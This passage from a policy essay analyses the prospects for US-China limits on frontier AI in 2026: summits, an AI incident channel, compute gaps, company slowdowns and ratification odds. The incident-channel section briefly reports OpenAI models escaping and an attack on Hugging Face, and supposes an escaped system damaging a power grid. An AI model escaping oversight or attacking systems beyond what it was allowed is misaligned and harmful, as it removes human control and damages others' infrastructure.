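One objection is that AI is too useful for any of these precedents to apply. The AI Frontiers article argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, while the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Each improvement in AI brings some further benefit, whereas a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't. It therefore prefers models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that everyone uses.

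Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and thinks such comparisons are useful even where the technologies differ. If a policy worked for uranium but would fail for chips, it helps to know why. The Baruch Plan is also valuable because a plan for AI could repeat its mistakes even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb.

The sceptics are probably right to doubt a treaty on AI in general. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to banning industrialisation in the late 19th century. But states did restrict some products of industrial chemistry, such as poison gas and exploding bullets, without restricting chemistry itself. A limit on the largest training runs would be similarly narrow, but harder to agree on than most of these precedents, because companies and armies expect to gain most from the largest runs.

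The AI Frontiers article concedes that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage. AI would then resemble nuclear weapons more closely, but the nearest precedent would be 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was racing to build it. Governments might do better to agree on limits while superintelligence is still hypothetical. It is easier to give up because no army depends on it yet, though nobody knows exactly what it could do.

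## Would the United States and China accept binding limits?

The United States and China probably won't accept binding limits soon. In 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the American account, their leaders also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions. None of this limits what a company or an army may build. A verified limit on frontier AI looks very unlikely in the next two years unless something frightens both governments.

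### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of AI talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The two countries had held one official meeting on AI risk before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi also endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington promoting business deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

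Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's 23–25 September visit to Washington. AI is the seventh item in the list of results published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). That item sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promises a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

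The White House calls the first of these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list still uses "AI", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name refers to AI in general, so it isn't evidence that the governments are negotiating about systems far beyond human ability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

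Handling AI alongside trade lets negotiators offer a concession on one in return for progress on the other, but it also means an unrelated dispute could end the AI talks. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan with Trump in September and November 2026.

### When would anyone use the incident channel?

Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also depends on both countries having domestic reporting rules, because an AI incident will usually begin inside a company, and the US government can't warn China about an incident it hasn't heard of. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which some people compare to the channel, connected leaders who controlled the weapons themselves. OpenAI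 took over a week to notice its models' escape in July, and state law probably didn't require it to report the attack on Hugging Face.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent than the hotline. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The promise was legally binding and covered a defined kind of event. An AI version could cover the theft of a frontier model, or a model attacking computers in the other country without its developer's consent.

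A channel could do the most good in the second case. If an escaped American system damaged a Chinese power grid, Beijing might well think that Washington had ordered the attack. A quick denial could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same denial. Agreeing in advance on what evidence to share, such as the system's logs, would help.

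A line of communication also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

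The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the article doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

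Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding seems to cover more kinds of military action, but so far only one side has described it. It also doesn't define "major" or "involved", so an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice might count as involved.

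Bessent stressed that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI. That probably made it easy to reach, since neither army has much to gain from a computer starting a war on its own.

Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

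The table places these results on the range from standards to binding limits.

| Result in 2026 | Closest category | What would make it stronger | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Discussion, perhaps information exchange | Technical experts, shared test results | No |
| Incident channel | Information exchange, with no known duty to report | A list of incidents and a deadline for reporting them | No |
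| Humans in military decisions | Soft law at most | A text that both governments publish | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | A statement of interest | Any definition | No |

None of these results even sets a standard in the strict sense, because the two countries have not announced a common test or definition. As of early December, they had announced nothing stronger. Their leaders are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

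### What the two governments say they want

Trump holds that the United States has to win. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He accepts that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management. But Bessent's answer to dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, which is close to the opposite of a joint limit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders' approaches at Shenzhen as contrasting.

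Xi sounds more open to limits. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes him as saying that the two countries may compete but "may cooperate even more", and that AI must stay under human control. His line that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" reads like a complaint about American controls on chip exports. Xi hasn't said that China would stop training a model, or let anyone check whether it had. In Shenzhen he called AI an engine of growth and urged the region to use more of it. China gives up very little by calling for human control, so the call is weak evidence that it would accept a cap.

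Each side has also suspected that slowing down was a trick by the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. The tone has since softened, but a proposal has a political problem if people in both capitals attack it as helping the other side, even if it favours neither.

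The distrust has other sources. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo in the spring accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times thought Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared losing the race. The former American officials in Chow's article defended the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a good reason to say as little as possible. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem with inspections, which no one has yet proposed here.

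### Equal limits with unequal effects

Even if both governments wanted a limit, they would have to decide what counts as fair, and they start from very different positions. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States has about five times as much of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers as China does. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take the Chinese site about 14 months. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

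The same rule for both countries can therefore cost them very different amounts:

| Rule | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country adds to its computing power | Further growth | Any chance of closing a five-to-one gap |
| Both have the same total, at China's present level | 80% of its computing power | Growth, but nothing it has now |
| No training run above 10^26 FLOP | Runs as large as one it has probably already done | Probably only future runs |

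A cap on the size of training runs looks like the best of these for China, because it restrains the leader more. The United States might accept one too, because American companies would still have about five times as many chips for running models and doing experiments, an advantage that matters more as AI does more of the research. The gap in ability is also much smaller than the gap in computing, since Chinese developers are only months behind.

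History suggests that unequal limits are hard to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China has refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, arguing that the larger arsenals should shrink first. In 2025 it had roughly 600 warheads and the United States had about 3,700 in its stockpile. If China expects to catch up in computing, it could make the same argument about chips.

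Export controls let the United States offer China chips in return for monitoring, but they also make the bargain harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they build up their own supply, so the offer may already be losing its value. Chips made in China would also be harder for outsiders to count, because they wouldn't appear in foreign manufacturers' sales records.

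Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". If so, the United States has little reason to bargain away a lead it expects to keep, though the best time to bargain is now if he is wrong. The administration's confidence in its lead is probably a bigger obstacle to a deal than anything China has said.

### The companies ask for a slowdown

Some of the strongest pressure for limits comes from the companies they would restrict. But the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which more than 1,200 AI company staff eventually signed, asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. The government could do so by funding verification research, without slowing AI development or getting China's agreement.

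The chief executives went further in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in an essay, "We must pace the frontier". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, he argued that stricter regulation would need cooperation between the United States and China, but that China must not become the dominant AI power. Sam Altman of OpenAI also cut back his company's development and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

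If only American companies slow down, nothing obliges Chinese companies to do the same, and Amodei himself warned that they might eventually pull ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A pause of a few weeks or months therefore doesn't need China's consent, but a pause of several years does.

The usual explanation for why companies that fear a catastrophe don't stop is that a less careful competitor would take their place. This is a reasonable argument for any one company, but every company can make it, and each tends to think it is the careful one. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company has slowed down. METR's October finding of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show that the slowdown wasn't real, because most of that progress must have come before the essay. But nobody outside the company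 has shown that the slowdown was large.

A company would make a more convincing offer by naming the point at which it would stop if particular rivals stopped too, and letting outsiders check. Pachocki's proposal for a limit based on pretraining loss is a step in this direction. Such an offer would also ease some of the suspicion in Beijing if the companies invited Chinese developers to join on the same terms.

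It's unclear how much the companies have influenced the diplomacy. In the week of the Washington summit, OpenAI called for secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to share information about threats. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council, and two days later the summit ended with an agreement on an incident channel. Bessent was already working on the channel, so the companies may have been asking for something that was already likely to happen. Neither government was open to slowing down, and the companies have got nothing from either on that issue beyond Trump's remark about minimum guardrails.

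### Voters and the Senate

American voters seem to be more cautious about AI than their government. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In a poll that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI, 64% said that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe, or that nobody ever should. But people answered both questions without being told that a limit might let China catch up, or being asked to give up anything themselves. They may also hold these opinions without basing their votes on them.

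The Chinese public appears to view AI more favorably than the American public does. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in China reach mostly educated people in cities, and the Chinese public has little direct influence on treaties. Still, Chinese leaders probably face less public pressure to slow AI than American leaders do.

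To ratify a treaty, an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 and the New START arms treaty in 2010 by 71 to 26. It rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1999, with 48 votes in favour. Trump might find it easier than a Democrat would to win over Republican senators, just as Ronald Reagan, who had a reputation as a hawk, had little trouble with the missile treaty.

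The United States can join a binding agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. In 1972, Congress approved the first US–Soviet limits on long-range missile launchers by ordinary legislation, which needs a majority in each house, though a bill now usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate. A president can also make some agreements alone. But a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way, and lawyers would argue about whether AI chips are armaments. A lasting cap on private companies would probably need new legislation anyway.

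China would have to consider how long an American commitment might last. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after the Obama administration negotiated it. If he and Xi signed an agreement at the end of 2027, his successor would take office about 13 months later. A law or treaty would reassure China more than the president's word, but a president can withdraw from a treaty too, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

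### What could other countries do?

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a cap without them would leave nearly all frontier development unrestricted. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a discouraging precedent. More than 120 countries voted for it, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have much more influence than their computing power suggests, because they supply chip-making machines, chips and memory that AI developers everywhere need. In principle, they could refuse to sell to anyone who rejected a limit, but this is hard to imagine because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and the Dutch machines contain American parts, which gives the United States a say over their sale. Their influence would be more useful for enforcing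 a deal that the United States and China had already made.

The EU is better placed to set conditions for its own market. It could require safety audits of any frontier model sold there, wherever it was trained. This is much weaker than a limit, because a company could still use a dangerous model internally. But rules in a large market can change what companies do elsewhere, and auditors would gain experience that could be useful for a later treaty.

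Other countries can also help prepare for a limit. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began working out how to detect nuclear tests with a shared network of seismic stations. When governments agreed on a treaty banning all tests twenty years later, much of the technical design was ready. Countries such as Switzerland or Singapore could do something similar for AI by building a data centre where American and Chinese engineers could test monitoring devices together, without either government having to commit to anything first. This is probably the most useful thing smaller countries could do while the United States and China refuse a limit, and it would cost far less than a frontier training run.

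### How likely is an agreement?

Most of the analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation unlikely anytime soon. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI essential to global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded after the May summit that the strategic competition was unchanged and that talks would manage tensions without resolving them. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House are even more pessimistic about reaching binding agreements without a crisis.

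Others are more hopeful, usually about smaller steps or a longer period. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published the view that long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. These views are compatible with the pessimistic ones, since dialogue can be worthwhile even if a cap on training is out of reach. Martin and Kelly's argument that restraint is rational for both countries is also compatible with pessimism, because governments often don't choose the option that is rational in a model.

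Words like "unlikely" are vague, so it helps to break the question into steps. The percentages below are rough guesses about a verified limit on frontier training by the end of 2028. Each applies only if the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Without a crisis | After a crisis that frightens both governments |
|---|---|---|
| Washington decides to seek a limit | 15% | 60% |
| Beijing decides to as well | 60% | 80% |
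| They agree on terms and inspections | 30% | 50% |
| Congress or the Senate approves | 60% | 80% |
| **All four** | **1.6%** | **19%** |

If the chance of such a crisis is one in ten, the overall chance of a limit is about 3%, and more than half of that comes from scenarios with a crisis. Someone could reasonably double or halve any of these figures. A total above 20% would be much harder to reach without assuming either a crisis or a change of mind in Washington. Even after a crisis, a deal would be far from certain, because the two governments would still have to agree on terms and inspections quickly.

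Some events in the next year would be good reasons to revise these guesses upwards:

- The two governments publish the same text on military AI, or a list of incidents that each must report.
- One of them uses the incident channel for something embarrassing, and the other answers.
- Technical experts take over the AI dialogue from trade officials and test a monitoring device together.
- Washington offers to relax chip controls in return for inspections.
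- Either government orders one of its own leading companies to pause for safety reasons, and the company complies.

The last of these would be the most informative, because the government would have to give something up. Another joint statement that AI should remain under human control would add little, since both leaders already say so.

The guesses should go down if the Miami summit passes without any mention of AI, or if the dialogue's meetings stop. A collapse of the trade truce, which is due to expire in January 2027, would be a bad sign, and a military confrontation over Taiwan would be a much worse one. New chip controls are harder to interpret. They could mean that Washington has given up on a deal, or that it wants a stronger position before bargaining.
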